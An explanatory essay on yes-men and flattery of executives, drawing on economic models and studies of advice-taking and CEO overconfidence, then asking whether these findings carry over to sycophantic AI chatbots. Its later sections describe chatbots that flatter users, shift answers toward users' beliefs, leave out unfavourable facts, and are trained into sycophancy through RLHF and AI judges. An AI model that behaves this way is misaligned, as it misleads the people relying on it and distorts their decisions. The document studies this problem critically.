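Subordinates may shade their advice even when the boss sincerely wants the truth. The economist Canice Prendergast explained how pay can cause this (*A Theory of "Yes Men"*, 1993). A boss often cannot see how hard a worker has looked for an answer and may never learn what the right answer was, but she can compare his report with her own opinion. If her opinion is at all well informed, careful work will tend to come closer to it than a lazy guess, so she can encourage effort by rewarding reports that match her view. But the worker can also earn the reward by finding out what she thinks and adjusting his report to fit.

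A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this distorts a report. Suppose the retail executive asks a planning manager how many of the company's shops can make money from expensive goods. Her opinion and his evidence each equal the true number plus an independent error with a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely errors spread.) The manager has also heard her opinion, but with a further error of variance 1. Neither has any other information about the number.

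The manager gets a bonus for matching his boss's opinion, so he tries to predict it from what he has heard she thinks and from his own evidence. What he has heard differs from her opinion by one error. His evidence differs from it by two, because he and she may each have misjudged the truth. If the errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance is 1 for what he has heard and 2 for his evidence. The best prediction weights each clue by one divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 1/2, or 2/3 and 1/3 as shares of the total. If his evidence points to 10 shops and he has heard that she thinks 16, he reports 2/3 × 16 + 1/3 × 10 = 14.

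His honest estimate of the truth would be 12. To reach it he should swap the weights, because his evidence is one error away from the truth and what he heard is two. So he is right to take some account of her opinion, but the bonus moves his report two shops closer to it, to 14. Suppose she does think 16. If she treats his 14 as independent evidence and averages it with her own view, she gets 15. If he had shown her his evidence instead, she would have got 13.

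A shrewd executive would expect the shading and try to correct for it. She can do so only in part, because she does not know exactly what the manager heard. Tripling his report and subtracting twice her own opinion gives her his evidence plus twice the error in what he heard. Doubling an error quadruples its variance, so the evidence she recovers has a variance of 5 instead of 1. The problem gets worse the better he knows her opinion:

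| What the manager knows of her opinion | Weight he gives it | His report | Variance of the evidence she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| A vague idea (error variance 4) | 1/3 | 12 | 2 |
| A fair idea (error variance 1) | 2/3 | 14 | 5 |
| Exactly what it is | 1 | 16 | She can recover nothing |

If she tells him outright that she thinks 16, he reports 16. She learns nothing from the report, and he has no reason to gather evidence.

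In Prendergast's model, the worker also decides how hard to look for evidence, and working harder makes the evidence more accurate, whereas the example fixes its accuracy. The example also treats the boss's and worker's estimates as equally accurate, but the boss's is less accurate in the summary of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Neither difference removes the worker's reason to lean towards the boss's view.

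Prendergast argues that a firm may sometimes do best to avoid incentive pay altogether. A manager on a fixed salary gains nothing by slanting his report, though he also has less reason to work hard on it. This distortion does not depend on workers disliking risk, which is how economists usually explain the drawbacks of incentive pay. Prendergast also expects the desire to conform to make decisions more centralised.

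Other economists doubt that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed "integrity contract" can make a worker both try hard and report truthfully. Competition does not reliably keep employees honest, however. Cummins and Nyman (2013) find in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that employees competing for a reward can agree too much with preconceived notions when they make investment decisions.

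An integrity contract cannot protect a chief executive from flattery by managers at other companies, because she has no contract with them to redesign. Users who rate a chatbot's answers without being able to check them are in much the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model, and they do not design the chatbot's incentives either.

Another objection, from Overcoming Bias, is that a boss in the model should hide her opinion for as long as possible, but real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own to impress. A manager whose staff all disagree with him looks incompetent to the people above him, so he makes sure his staff know what to say. Even a chief executive has to impress investors, customers and suppliers.

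These explanations are guesses, but they suggest that some real bosses may prefer agreement to information. Prendergast's model leaves this out, because the boss in it loses information by accident. Employees can also have an incentive to disagree. One reader commented under the post that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where he had worked, perhaps because engineers like to look cleverer than managers.

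### When advice changes nothing

Even if the planning manager reports 10, his honesty helps only if the executive moves towards his number. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people less willing to move towards an adviser's view. The researchers expected power to make people surer of their own judgement, and therefore less likely to revise it. The opposite result was also plausible, because earlier studies had found that powerful people are good at concentrating on whatever serves their goals. A powerful person who wanted the right answer might have made better use of advice.

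In three of their four studies, participants estimated some quantities, saw another person's estimates and then gave final answers. The researchers calculated the weight that each participant gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 16, hears an advisor say 10 and settles on 13 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, which is the same as averaging the two estimates. Most people give advice less weight than this, although averaging is a sensible rule when they can't tell who is better informed, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

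In one experiment, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each contained. Some then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power, and others about a time when they lacked it. A control group described their meals over the past three days. Everyone then saw the correct answers, rounded to the nearest dollar and presented as another participant's estimates.

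People who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of .19, compared with .28 for those who had written about lacking it and .26 for the control group. If a first guess was $20 too low, accurate advice would raise it by about $3.80 in the powerful group and $5.60 in the powerless one. The control group weighted the advice much like the powerless group did, so the difference seems to arise because people who felt powerful listened less. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

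Because the advice was always right, ignoring it was bound to be a mistake. The last experiment was a fairer test because the advice varied in quality. See and colleagues asked 126 students to estimate tuition fees at seven American universities and gave them advice from randomly chosen earlier participants. Students who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of .19, compared with .25 for those who had written about lacking power.

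The powerful group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average, and the powerless group's by $8,748. The article's abstract presents this as a finding that power made people less accurate, but the difference misses the usual standard for statistical significance. If power had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. The groups differed more clearly in how much they would have gained by always averaging their guesses with the advice. Doing so would have cut the powerful group's average error by $1,542, but the powerless group's by only $498. Chance would produce a difference like that about 1% of the time.

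Students in both groups were more confident after seeing the advice and having a chance to revise their answers. See and colleagues suspect that the powerless group gained confidence from using the advice, and the powerful group from sticking to their own answers. No group reviewed its answers without advice, so a second look alone may have raised their confidence. If the researchers are right, though, an executive who consults ten people and ignores them all may end up more confident in her plan than if she had consulted nobody.

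The other two studies measured power instead of manipulating it. Among 63 undergraduates, those who agreed more with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" gave less weight to advice (a correlation of −.33). The statements were about relationships in general, so the effect may not require a high position. The owner of a small shop, for example, might feel as powerful at work as an executive does.

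The remaining study surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. They rated their own power at work, for example over pay and hiring, and an average of four coworkers rated how open each of them was to other people's opinions. Of the four studies, this one is the closest to a real company, but its evidence is the weakest. The raw correlation between power and taking advice was −.09, which could easily be chance. The link became significant, though still small, once the researchers controlled for sex, how long the coworkers had known the person and how good a leader they thought the person was.

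Confidence accounts for only part of power's effect. When See and colleagues controlled for confidence, the estimated effect shrank from −.21 to −.11 in the final tuition experiment, but only from −.16 to −.14 in the coin experiment. They found no sign that mood or a failure to consider other people's viewpoints explained the rest.

Writing about power for a few minutes is a weak substitute for running a company for ten years. Long experience of power might strengthen the effect, or it might teach a leader whose advice to trust. The advice in the experiments was also only a number from a stranger, whereas a finance director can explain her reasoning and keep arguing. Nor did the participants' reputations depend on their first guesses. See and colleagues suggest that people who have committed themselves in public may resist advice even more, which would apply to most chief executives with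 a failing strategy.

Leaders may readily accept agreement but resist correction. This would explain why powerful people seemed very open to what their colleagues told them in the research on flattery, but not in these experiments. Praise and agreement don't ask an executive to change an opinion, while the advice in these experiments called for participants to change their answers. This explanation is a guess, because See and colleagues did not compare advice that supported participants' views with advice that contradicted them. The same people may well both attract flattery and resist advice, since Park and colleagues cite evidence that directors and managers give high-status chief executives, who attract the most flattery, more power and discretion.

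### How ignored advice leads to silence

A leader who ignores advice may eventually stop getting it. Colleagues notice who listens. In the survey by See and colleagues, coworkers who rated the same person largely agreed about how open that person was to advice. A store manager who has watched the chief executive ignore three warnings has little reason to give a fourth. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave futility as a reason for keeping quiet. Morrison and Milliken suggested that silence can deepen the feeling of futility until employees become apathetic and withdraw.

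Centralisation could make this worse. Prendergast expects yes-men to lead a company to make more of its decisions at the top, and Morrison and Milliken expect silence to spread under those conditions. The executive might then mistake the silence for agreement. This sequence is plausible but untested, because none of these researchers followed the same leader and staff for long enough to observe it.

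In See and colleagues' survey, the more open to advice coworkers thought someone was, the better a leader they tended to consider that person, with a correlation of .57. Part of that may be a general tendency to rate likeable colleagues highly on everything. Some leaders may resist advice because they think taking it looks weak, but the survey gives them little reason to think that listening will make coworkers respect them less.

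## What overconfident chief executives cost their firms

Researchers have estimated the cost of overconfidence mostly from acquisitions, because the terms are public and investors react to them within days. Few chief executives will take a personality test, so researchers inferred overconfidence from what executives did with their own money, what journalists wrote about them and how much more they earned than their colleagues.

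### Measuring overconfidence without asking

Companies often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Suppose the retail executive has an option to buy shares at $10 and they now trade at $20. She could buy at $10, sell at $20 and invest the profit elsewhere. She has good reason to, because she can't sell the option itself, and her job and much of her wealth already depend on the company. If she waits, she is betting that the shares will keep rising under her leadership.

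Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used this bet to classify the chief executives of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They called an executive overconfident if he had at least once kept an option into its final year while the shares were 40% or more above the option's exercise price. The median gap was 253%.

An executive might also hold on to options because he knows something good about the company that investors don't, but then he should profit from waiting. On average, these executives would have done at least as well by cashing in a year earlier and buying a fund that tracked the American stock market. Some did profit, so Malmendier and Tate separated them from the rest. Only the executives who lost by waiting made significantly more acquisitions than their peers, although the difference between them and those who profited could be due to chance.

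Late exercise could also reflect a taste for risk. An executive who thinks his company's shares are underpriced has a reason to avoid paying for acquisitions with them, whereas one who merely enjoys risk does not. The late exercisers did favour cash, but only slightly, so this argument is weaker than the one about inside knowledge. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, since more than two-thirds of them had made other trades in their company's shares or options in the previous two years. A critic could still say that they were simply bad with money. Malmendier and Tate reply that they erred consistently in one direction, by expecting too much of their own companies.

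As a check, the researchers compared how many articles in five business publications described each executive as "confident" or "optimistic" with how many used words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal". This measure can reflect a talent for publicity instead of overconfidence, because the executive was describing himself in 55% of the "confident" articles. Journalists may also call an executive confident because he has just bought a company, so the researchers counted only articles published before his first acquisition. The press and option measures were only weakly correlated (.1), but both predicted more acquisitions.

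Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick had earlier used pay to measure chief executives' self-importance. They divided the chief executive's cash pay by that of the second-highest-paid executive, on the theory that people who think they matter most arrange to be paid accordingly. However, a large gap may reflect the board as much as the chief executive. Paredes (2005), in *Too Much Pay, Too Much Deference*, describes a school of thought in which high pay shows that directors are too weak or too friendly to refuse it. Paredes also suggests that high pay can cause overconfidence, because an executive takes it as proof of success.

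Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, object to the word "overconfidence". Even if most acquisitions lose money for the buyer's shareholders, an executive may have good reasons to think that hers will not, and an observer who doesn't know the odds for that deal can't say that she is too confident about it. This objection is stronger against judgements of single decisions than against Malmendier and Tate, who compared groups of executives and found that investors reacted worse to one group's acquisitions.

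### The price of acquisitions

The executives who held their options too long made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in the sample, compared with 11% for the others. Malmendier and Tate report this as a 65% difference in odds. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market if the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% if he was not. For a company worth $10 billion, those are losses of $90 million and $12 million.

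About a tenth of the chief executives were classified as overconfident, and their bids accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around announcements. That is 49%, although the article gives the share as 44%. These losses reflect investors' judgment of the deals in the first few days, which may have been wrong.

Wayne Huizenga, chief executive of the video-rental chain Blockbuster, fit the pattern. He kept stock options until their final year and made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott, who ran the hotel company Marriott International for all 15 years of the study, never held an option that long and made no acquisitions large enough to count.

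Praise seems to raise the price an executive will pay for an acquisition. Hayward and Hambrick (1997) studied the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's earlier market value, in 106 large acquisitions. Each highly favourable article about the buyer's chief executive was associated with a 4.8% increase in the premium. The buyer's shareholders lost more when the premium was higher and the signs of hubris were stronger.

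Chatterjee and Hambrick repeated the test on 131 acquisitions made between 2001 and 2008, and added a measure of narcissism, meaning an inflated view of oneself and a constant need to have it confirmed. One highly favourable article in the previous year was associated with a premium of 35% instead of 28% among less narcissistic executives, and 43% instead of 29% among highly narcissistic ones. For a target worth $1 billion before the bid, those differences amount to $70 million and $140 million.

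The researchers controlled for the buyer's recent stock returns and amount of press coverage, so the result is not just due to successful companies having more to spend. But they did not measure confidence directly or assign the articles at random. In a second sample of 152 chief executives at computer companies, press praise again had more effect on narcissists, this time on how much they spent on research, equipment and acquisitions. The narcissists' spending also responded less to how well the company had done. Awards from business magazines had no clear effect, perhaps because too few of the executives had won one.

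### Overinvestment

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, use a simple model to explain why an overconfident executive invests too much. With interest rates at zero, as the model assumes, a company should keep investing until the last dollar it puts in brings back exactly one dollar. Suppose the retail executive overestimates the return on her projects by 25%. She will keep investing until she expects the last dollar to bring back one dollar, when it will actually bring back 1/1.25, or 80 cents. She expects a profit on every dollar between those two points, but each one loses money.

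An overconfident chief executive overinvests less when she has to raise the money by selling new shares. She thinks investors undervalue the company, so selling them shares looks to her like giving away part of it. Her investment should therefore rise and fall with the cash the company has in hand, while a realistic executive's should not. Malmendier and Tate tested this on 477 large companies and found that investment followed cash more closely under overconfident executives, particularly at companies that depended on issuing shares.

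### Where overconfidence helps

Overconfidence can also help companies innovate. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh used option and press measures like those above to study American companies from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in research, obtained more patents and received more citations for them. These companies also got more innovation out of each dollar of research spending. The benefit appeared only in innovative industries, so it would not help the retail executive much.

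A chief executive can lose her job over one failed project, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so executives may be more cautious than shareholders would like. Paredes points out that overconfidence could bring their risk-taking closer to the right level. Some evidence suggests that investors agree. According to IR Impact's *CEOs should be confident*, researchers at Nanyang Technological University analysed almost 7,000 transcripts of chief executives' television interviews to identify executives who credited themselves for success and blamed luck for failure. Investors reacted best to acquisitions by executives who did this moderately.

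Narcissistic executives don't seem to cost their companies much on average either. In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) scored the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer companies from signs such as the size of their photographs in annual reports and how often they said "I" in interviews. Securities analysts rated 40 of the executives for narcissism, and their ratings closely matched the scores, with a correlation of .82.

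*It's all about me* found that narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and had bigger wins and bigger losses, but their companies generally performed no better or worse than others in the same industries. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) credits the study with starting much of the later research on the subject, and adds that narcissism went with more and larger acquisitions. In the 2011 study, however, narcissists did not spend more or pay higher premiums in general, and stood out mainly after the press had praised them.

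### Bold bets and stubborn ones

These findings seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that overconfident executives persisted with failing strategies. Favourable press coverage was associated with bigger risks in the acquisition studies but with less strategic change in the flattery survey, at least before the researchers controlled for flattery.

Both patterns make sense if overconfident people expect too much from their own plans. The retail executive may keep her upmarket shops open because she overestimates what they will earn, and buy a luxury chain because she overestimates what she could do with it. Malmendier and Tate allow for both errors in an extension of their model. In it, an executive who must sell shares to raise money invests too little if she overrates the existing business more than the new project, and too much if she overrates the new project more. The model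 is about finance, but the same distinction applies to strategy.

Some bold moves are also stubborn. If the executive buys the luxury chain, she makes a large, risky purchase to go further in the direction that is already failing. By his fifth or sixth acquisition, Huizenga was arguably continuing a strategy too. Chatterjee and Hambrick admit that their measure can't distinguish spending on a new direction from spending on the old one. They suggest that encouragement may mainly lead executives to do more of what they were already doing, and might even discourage real change.

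The record of award-winning executives is just as ambiguous. *The Superstar CEO Curse*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that after a chief executive won a major award, the company's stock returned about 4% a year less than those of similar companies for three years. Winners may have become reckless, or too afraid of losing their reputation to change anything. They may also have had less time for their companies, since winning an award doubled the odds that an executive would write a book.

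The predicted effect of an agreeable chatbot therefore depends on what the user already wants to do. It should make the shop owner more likely to open his second shop if he wants to expand, and more likely to keep that shop open at a loss if he wants to persist. The research on executives gives less support to the idea that AI praise makes people bolder in general. An experiment that measured only average risk-taking could miss the effect, because cautious users would take fewer risks and adventurous users would take more.

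### What a board can prevent

The cost of overconfidence also depends on how well the board can restrain the executive. In Hayward and Hambrick's study, the link between hubris and acquisition premiums was stronger when many directors were the company's own managers, and when the chief executive also chaired the board. Later research found that overconfidence had less effect on how many companies an executive bought when the board was fairly small and consisted mostly of outsiders. The difference was largest for purchases outside the company's own industry.

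Better pay incentives are unlikely to limit the damage from overconfidence because, as Malmendier and Tate observe, an overconfident executive already believes he is making money for shareholders and has staked his own fortune on it. They recommend more active independent directors and more reliance on outside finance, since a lender can refuse to fund a bad idea.

A more independent board is not always better, however. According to Wright State University, a study of 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014 found that companies did worse when the chief executive was the only insider on the board. These executives received an average of $4.7 million more than their company's size, industry and similar factors would predict, and their boards permitted more financial misconduct. One possible reason is that the outside directors have no other manager on the board to tell them what the chief executive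 leaves out.

Chief executives can also disregard useful knowledge that their directors have. In a study of 300 large American companies, reported by INSEAD Knowledge, narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked. They were less influenced by what other directors had seen at other companies, and the most narcissistic may even have done the opposite to show their superiority.

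Paredes proposes that companies appoint a "chief naysayer" to look for flaws in a plan before they commit to it. He concedes that constant attention to risks could make executives too timid, and that a decisive, overconfident leader may be better than a hesitant one. A naysayer also has to persuade the executive, whereas a board can vote down an acquisition without persuading her.

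## Three views on whether the findings carry over to AI

The retail executive has a board that can vote down a bad acquisition, while the shop owner can sign a lease without anyone's approval. His bank might refuse him a loan, but if a chatbot's agreement affects him the way colleagues' flattery affects her, he still has less protection than she does.

Writers disagree about whether the findings on flattered executives carry over to AI. Of those who expect harm, some think it will affect everyone who uses a chatbot, while others think it will mostly affect powerful people, who already hear few objections.

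### Flatterers for everyone

Zorina Khan of Bowdoin College compares the deference of AI systems with the flattery in *King Lear* and *Julius Caesar*. Lear's daughters flattered him because he had a kingdom to give away, but a chatbot flatters even people who have nothing to give. The media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington (2026) argues that AI's constant agreement with its users may be more dangerous than its tendency to make things up. Of the 249 experts surveyed for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 82.3% predicted that talking to a chatbot would push people further towards the option they already favoured.

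Part of the case is that a chatbot can flatter someone far more often than colleagues do. The colleagues in Park's survey each admitted to about four exaggerated compliments a year on the executive's strategic insight. The shop owner could get that many from a chatbot in one evening without burdening anyone, and he could keep discussing his plan with it after a friend might have tired of the subject.

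He may also have less reason to doubt them. According to Fortune (2026), participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering and less flattering chatbots as about equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says that flattery works even on people who recognise it, which fits the results of the department-store leaflet study.

The commercial motive belongs to the company rather than the chatbot. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) warns that AI tools expose people to the incentives of the for-profit companies behind them. Cheng and colleagues describe how those incentives could make sycophancy worse over time. Users trust a flattering model more and come back to it, so developers have little reason to make it blunter. If developers also train on users' ratings, each round of training can make the model more flattering.

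Users who can't check an answer may reward agreement, like the boss in Prendergast's yes-man model. They also reveal their opinions all the time, often without meaning to, which makes them similar to the boss who tells the manager her opinion outright. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a question can imply an opinion, as when someone asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. A shop owner who asks how to finance his second shop has already revealed that he wants one.

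Shapira and colleagues also give a formula for how far training amplifies raters' preference for agreement. In an idealised version of preference training, the model's probability of giving an answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", the score comes from the reward model, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that before this training, 30% of a model's answers agree with the shop owner's mistaken forecast and the rest correct it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 59% of the time, which is the overall rate in HH-RLHF once ties are excluded. Under the standard model of such choices, agreeing answers score higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 38% if β is 1, to 73% if β is 5, and to 94% if β is 10.

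Apart from the 59%, these numbers are invented, and they hold only if the two kinds of answer differ in nothing else that raters care about. If raters valued accuracy enough, the same calculation would show training reducing agreement. The effect is also small where the model rarely agreed before training. If only 1 answer in 1,000 agreed with the false forecast, training with β at 5 would raise that to about 6 in 1,000. Training should therefore do less damage to answers about facts the model knows well than to answers about open questions, such as whether a second shop will succeed.

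This argument depends on how much raters favour agreement, which is not well settled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that high stakes changed this preference in opposite directions in two datasets. Among Chatbot Arena's voters, who are ordinary users, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, whose raters only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. The Chatbot Arena voters seem more like the shop owner, so their results give some support to the worry about users' ratings.

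Developers also train models on the verdicts of AI judges, so human raters are not the only possible cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model using a judge whose instructions either emphasised these values or played them down. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised them. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer could therefore make a chatbot somewhat more sycophantic just by instructing the judge to favour supportive answers.

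### Why powerful users might lose most

The AI industry analyst Kashyap Kompella argues in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* that senior executives are particularly at risk because they already hear little disagreement. A chatbot can seem like a way round cautious employees and advisers, but the executive's wording can steer its answers. Kompella's example is the prompt "explain why divestment is correct", which assumes the conclusion the executive should be testing.

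Kompella cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when the user sounded certain. If flattered executives are surer of their judgement, their prompts may sound more certain and get more agreement. This could happen even if the chatbot didn't know the user ran a company.

More worryingly, a chatbot may turn her against the people who still disagree with her. Suppose the retail executive tells it that her finance director is obstructive and asks how to manage him. The chatbot has only her side of the story, and may endorse it and suggest a formal warning. Kompella points out that the company could then lose information, because the "obstructive" colleague may be the one challenging a bad strategy. A shop owner who gets the same advice about his accountant can change accountants, but an executive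 who follows it could discourage a whole management team from speaking up.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, gives a different reason. According to Angelo (2026) in Fortune, he wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the work that remains after AI has produced something. "Psychosis" is a loose term here for excessive faith in AI. His argument is about missing feedback and would hold even if the AI never flattered anyone. But it fits Park and colleagues' suggestion that praise most affects people with no clear measure of how well they are doing.

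Powerful people may also use a chatbot selectively. See and colleagues found that people who felt powerful gave less weight to advice. Thomson Reuters describes a leader at the games publisher Krafton who sought out AI that agreed with him, and observes that an executive can ignore a single AI adviser when its advice is inconvenient and exploit it when it agrees. If the retail executive does both, she may collect endorsements and think she has consulted widely.

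Executives seem to consult AI often. Kompella cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives regularly used it to support their decisions. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, cites a study by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives had more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends. The SAP result is less alarming than it sounds because few people seek advice on corporate strategy from their relatives.

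*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports more direct evidence from an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Those who consulted ChatGPT about a share price became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who consulted their peers. The experiment doesn't show that power made the difference, because it had no comparison group of people without power.

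One claim is that AI flattery distorts a powerful person's judgement more than an ordinary person's. A separate claim, easily confused with it, is that the same distortion does more damage when the person decides for others. The shop owner can lose his savings and put a few people out of work, while the retail executive can close 200 shops. The claim about damage could be true even if flattery swayed the executive slightly less than the shop owner, so an experiment on susceptibility can't refute it.

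### Does one more flatterer matter?

One objection to the claim about susceptibility is that a person who already has many flatterers may gain little confidence from another. If so, AI would affect the shop owner more than the executive.

Suppose each flatterer, human or chatbot, removes a fifth of a person's remaining self-doubt. Ten human flatterers leave the executive with 0.8^10, or about 11%, of her original doubt, so a chatbot then removes only about 2% of the original. The shop owner has no human flatterers, so the chatbot removes 20% of his. With these invented numbers, the chatbot's effect on him is about nine times as large.

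The evidence on saturation is mixed. The department-store leaflet had less effect on people who had just written about a quality they valued in themselves, as the objection would predict. But Chatterjee and Hambrick found that favourable press coverage was associated with a larger increase in acquisition premiums when chief executives were narcissistic, and these executives presumably had less self-doubt to begin with. Some people with a high opinion of themselves may want praise more than other people do. Neither study varied how much flattery a person was already getting.

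Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at MIT are running experiments that may help, because they measure people's confidence before exposing them to different levels of sycophancy. LaMontagne explains that the researchers distinguish verbal sycophancy (flattery and reassurance) from numerical sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards the user's belief. They doubt that either is always harmful. A hesitant new employee, for example, might use good advice better if it came with encouragement.

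This distinction weakens the objection. An executive with ten flatterers may be immune to another compliment, but a chatbot can still mislead her by shifting its sales forecast towards hers. The planning manager who reported 14 profitable shops when his evidence pointed to 10 misled her without praising her.

The objection also assumes that the chatbot doesn't replace any of the people around an executive. If she has ten flatterers and one honest critic, an eleventh flatterer would do little harm unless she stopped calling the critic. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) analyses how this could happen with a board. An executive who tells her directors more can get better advice from them, but also makes it easier for them to monitor her. If an AI system gives her some of that advice in private, she has less reason to tell them anything. Accurate AI could have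 this effect as easily as flattering AI, perhaps more easily, so making chatbots less sycophantic would not prevent it.

### Why the comparison might fail

A chatbot has no career to protect, and coworkers can't shun it as a troublemaker. An executive can show a chatbot her plan at any hour, before her reputation depends on it, and ask what is wrong with it.

One version of this argument is an answer from ChatGPT that Hetzscholdt published in *Prompt*. The question was whether senior executives should test their statements and product ideas on powerful AI models. According to the answer, staff filter the information that reaches executives, and AI can partly make up for this if the executive tells it not to be agreeable. The recommended prompts included "Try very hard to prove me wrong." The argument is reasonable, but an AI system's endorsement of AI advice is weak evidence for it, particularly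 because the question was yes-or-no and the answer began with "Yes".

The option of asking for criticism also exposes a flaw in the analogy with Prendergast's yes-man. Once the planning manager has heard that his boss thinks 16 shops can make money, she can't make him forget it, but a user whose chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations can start a new one and ask again without giving his opinion. A yes-man may also have gathered no evidence, whereas a chatbot still has general knowledge that users can draw on by asking a neutral question, though many may not ask one.

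Sceptics have a stronger argument that does not depend on careful prompting. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that a chatbot favoured arguments for the user's initial leaning but still tended to move people away from it. The paper's explanation is that even a biased answer can include something the user had not considered.

Suppose ten true facts bear on whether the second shop will succeed, five in favour and five against. The owner thinks each favourable fact doubles the odds of success and each unfavourable one halves them. If he weighed all ten, he would rate success and failure as equally likely. But he has thought only of the five in favour, so he starts at 32 to 1. The chatbot then lists those five and only three of the five against. If he realises he has already counted the favourable ones, the three new facts bring him down to 4 to 1, which is still too optimistic but much closer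 to the truth. If he treats the repetition as fresh evidence, he goes up to 128 to 1.

A flattering answer can improve a shop owner's judgement or make it worse, depending on what he already knew and whether he mistakes repetition for confirmation. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes the worse outcome, using a mathematical model from MIT in which a chatbot limited to true facts still misleads a user, a little more with each exchange, by choosing which facts to present. The article calls this spiral guaranteed, however sceptical the user is at first. That seems too strong for a shop owner who also talks to his accountant, and a chatbot that mentions three objections in its first answer is less selective than the argument requires.

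A chatbot is also a single source, so its praise is less likely to look like a consensus than praise from many respected peers. If the shop owner asked three chatbots and they agreed, that could look like a consensus, but companies train their models in similar ways, so the three may share the same bias.

Some proponents of AI advice want boards to use it too. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD told the IoD, a British association of company directors, that AI could help close the information gap between a board and its managers. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that AI could also detect patterns of deference, such as a chair becoming too sympathetic to the chief executive. A chatbot that agreed too readily with the directors would create a separate problem, but it would not add to the agreement the chief executive already hears.

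Chief executives seem receptive to advice from AI. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that 94% of 500 chief executives polled thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. To meet that standard, AI would only have to advise better than the worst director. The article also reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system as a voting director in October 2025.

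Finally, the harm from a flattering chatbot depends on what it replaces. In a letter to Science quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that comparisons between AI and humans may use the wrong humans. Highly rated online comments and expert answers may be franker than ordinary conversation, in which people flatter one another too. A mildly sycophantic chatbot could be an improvement for the retail executive if she would otherwise have asked a director who wants her help with a board seat, but probably not for the shop owner if he would otherwise have asked his accountant. Meng does not deny the problem, and describes it as a predictable result of training on users' preferences.

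### Comparing the conditions

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) says that human and AI flattery are alike in some ways and very different in others. Human flatterers steer a conversation towards subjects they can praise, while a chatbot mostly waits for the user to state a view. Human flatterers also adjust to the target's personality over time. The paper says that AI does not do this, but memory features are changing that.

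The table compares the conditions that seem most likely to affect how much harm flattery does.

| Condition | Executive and her colleagues | User and a chatbot | Likely difference for the chatbot's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Colleagues want promotion, board seats or goodwill | The chatbot has no career, but its developer profits when users return | Less suspicion of praise |
| Credibility | Senior peers have run companies themselves | Fluent, detailed answers on almost any subject | More effect on users who see AI as an expert |
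| Number of voices | Many colleagues who seem to agree independently | Usually one source, available at any hour | Less appearance of consensus, more repetition |
| Selective omission | Colleagues leave out awkward facts to please or to protect themselves | Answers favour points that support the user's view | Similar bias, but easier to test with a neutral question |
| Information supplied | Inside knowledge of the company, if people pass it on | Wide general knowledge, but only those inside facts that someone has recorded and shared | More new objections, fewer local warnings |
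| Outside correction | Directors, investors, journalists and rivals can see the strategy | Often nobody else sees the conversation | Fewer chances for someone to object |

The information row needs a caution, because a chatbot helps the executive much less with what the people around her know and won't say than with what none of them knows. It can tell her that upmarket moves often fail, but not that her store managers are hiding returned goods in the stockroom.

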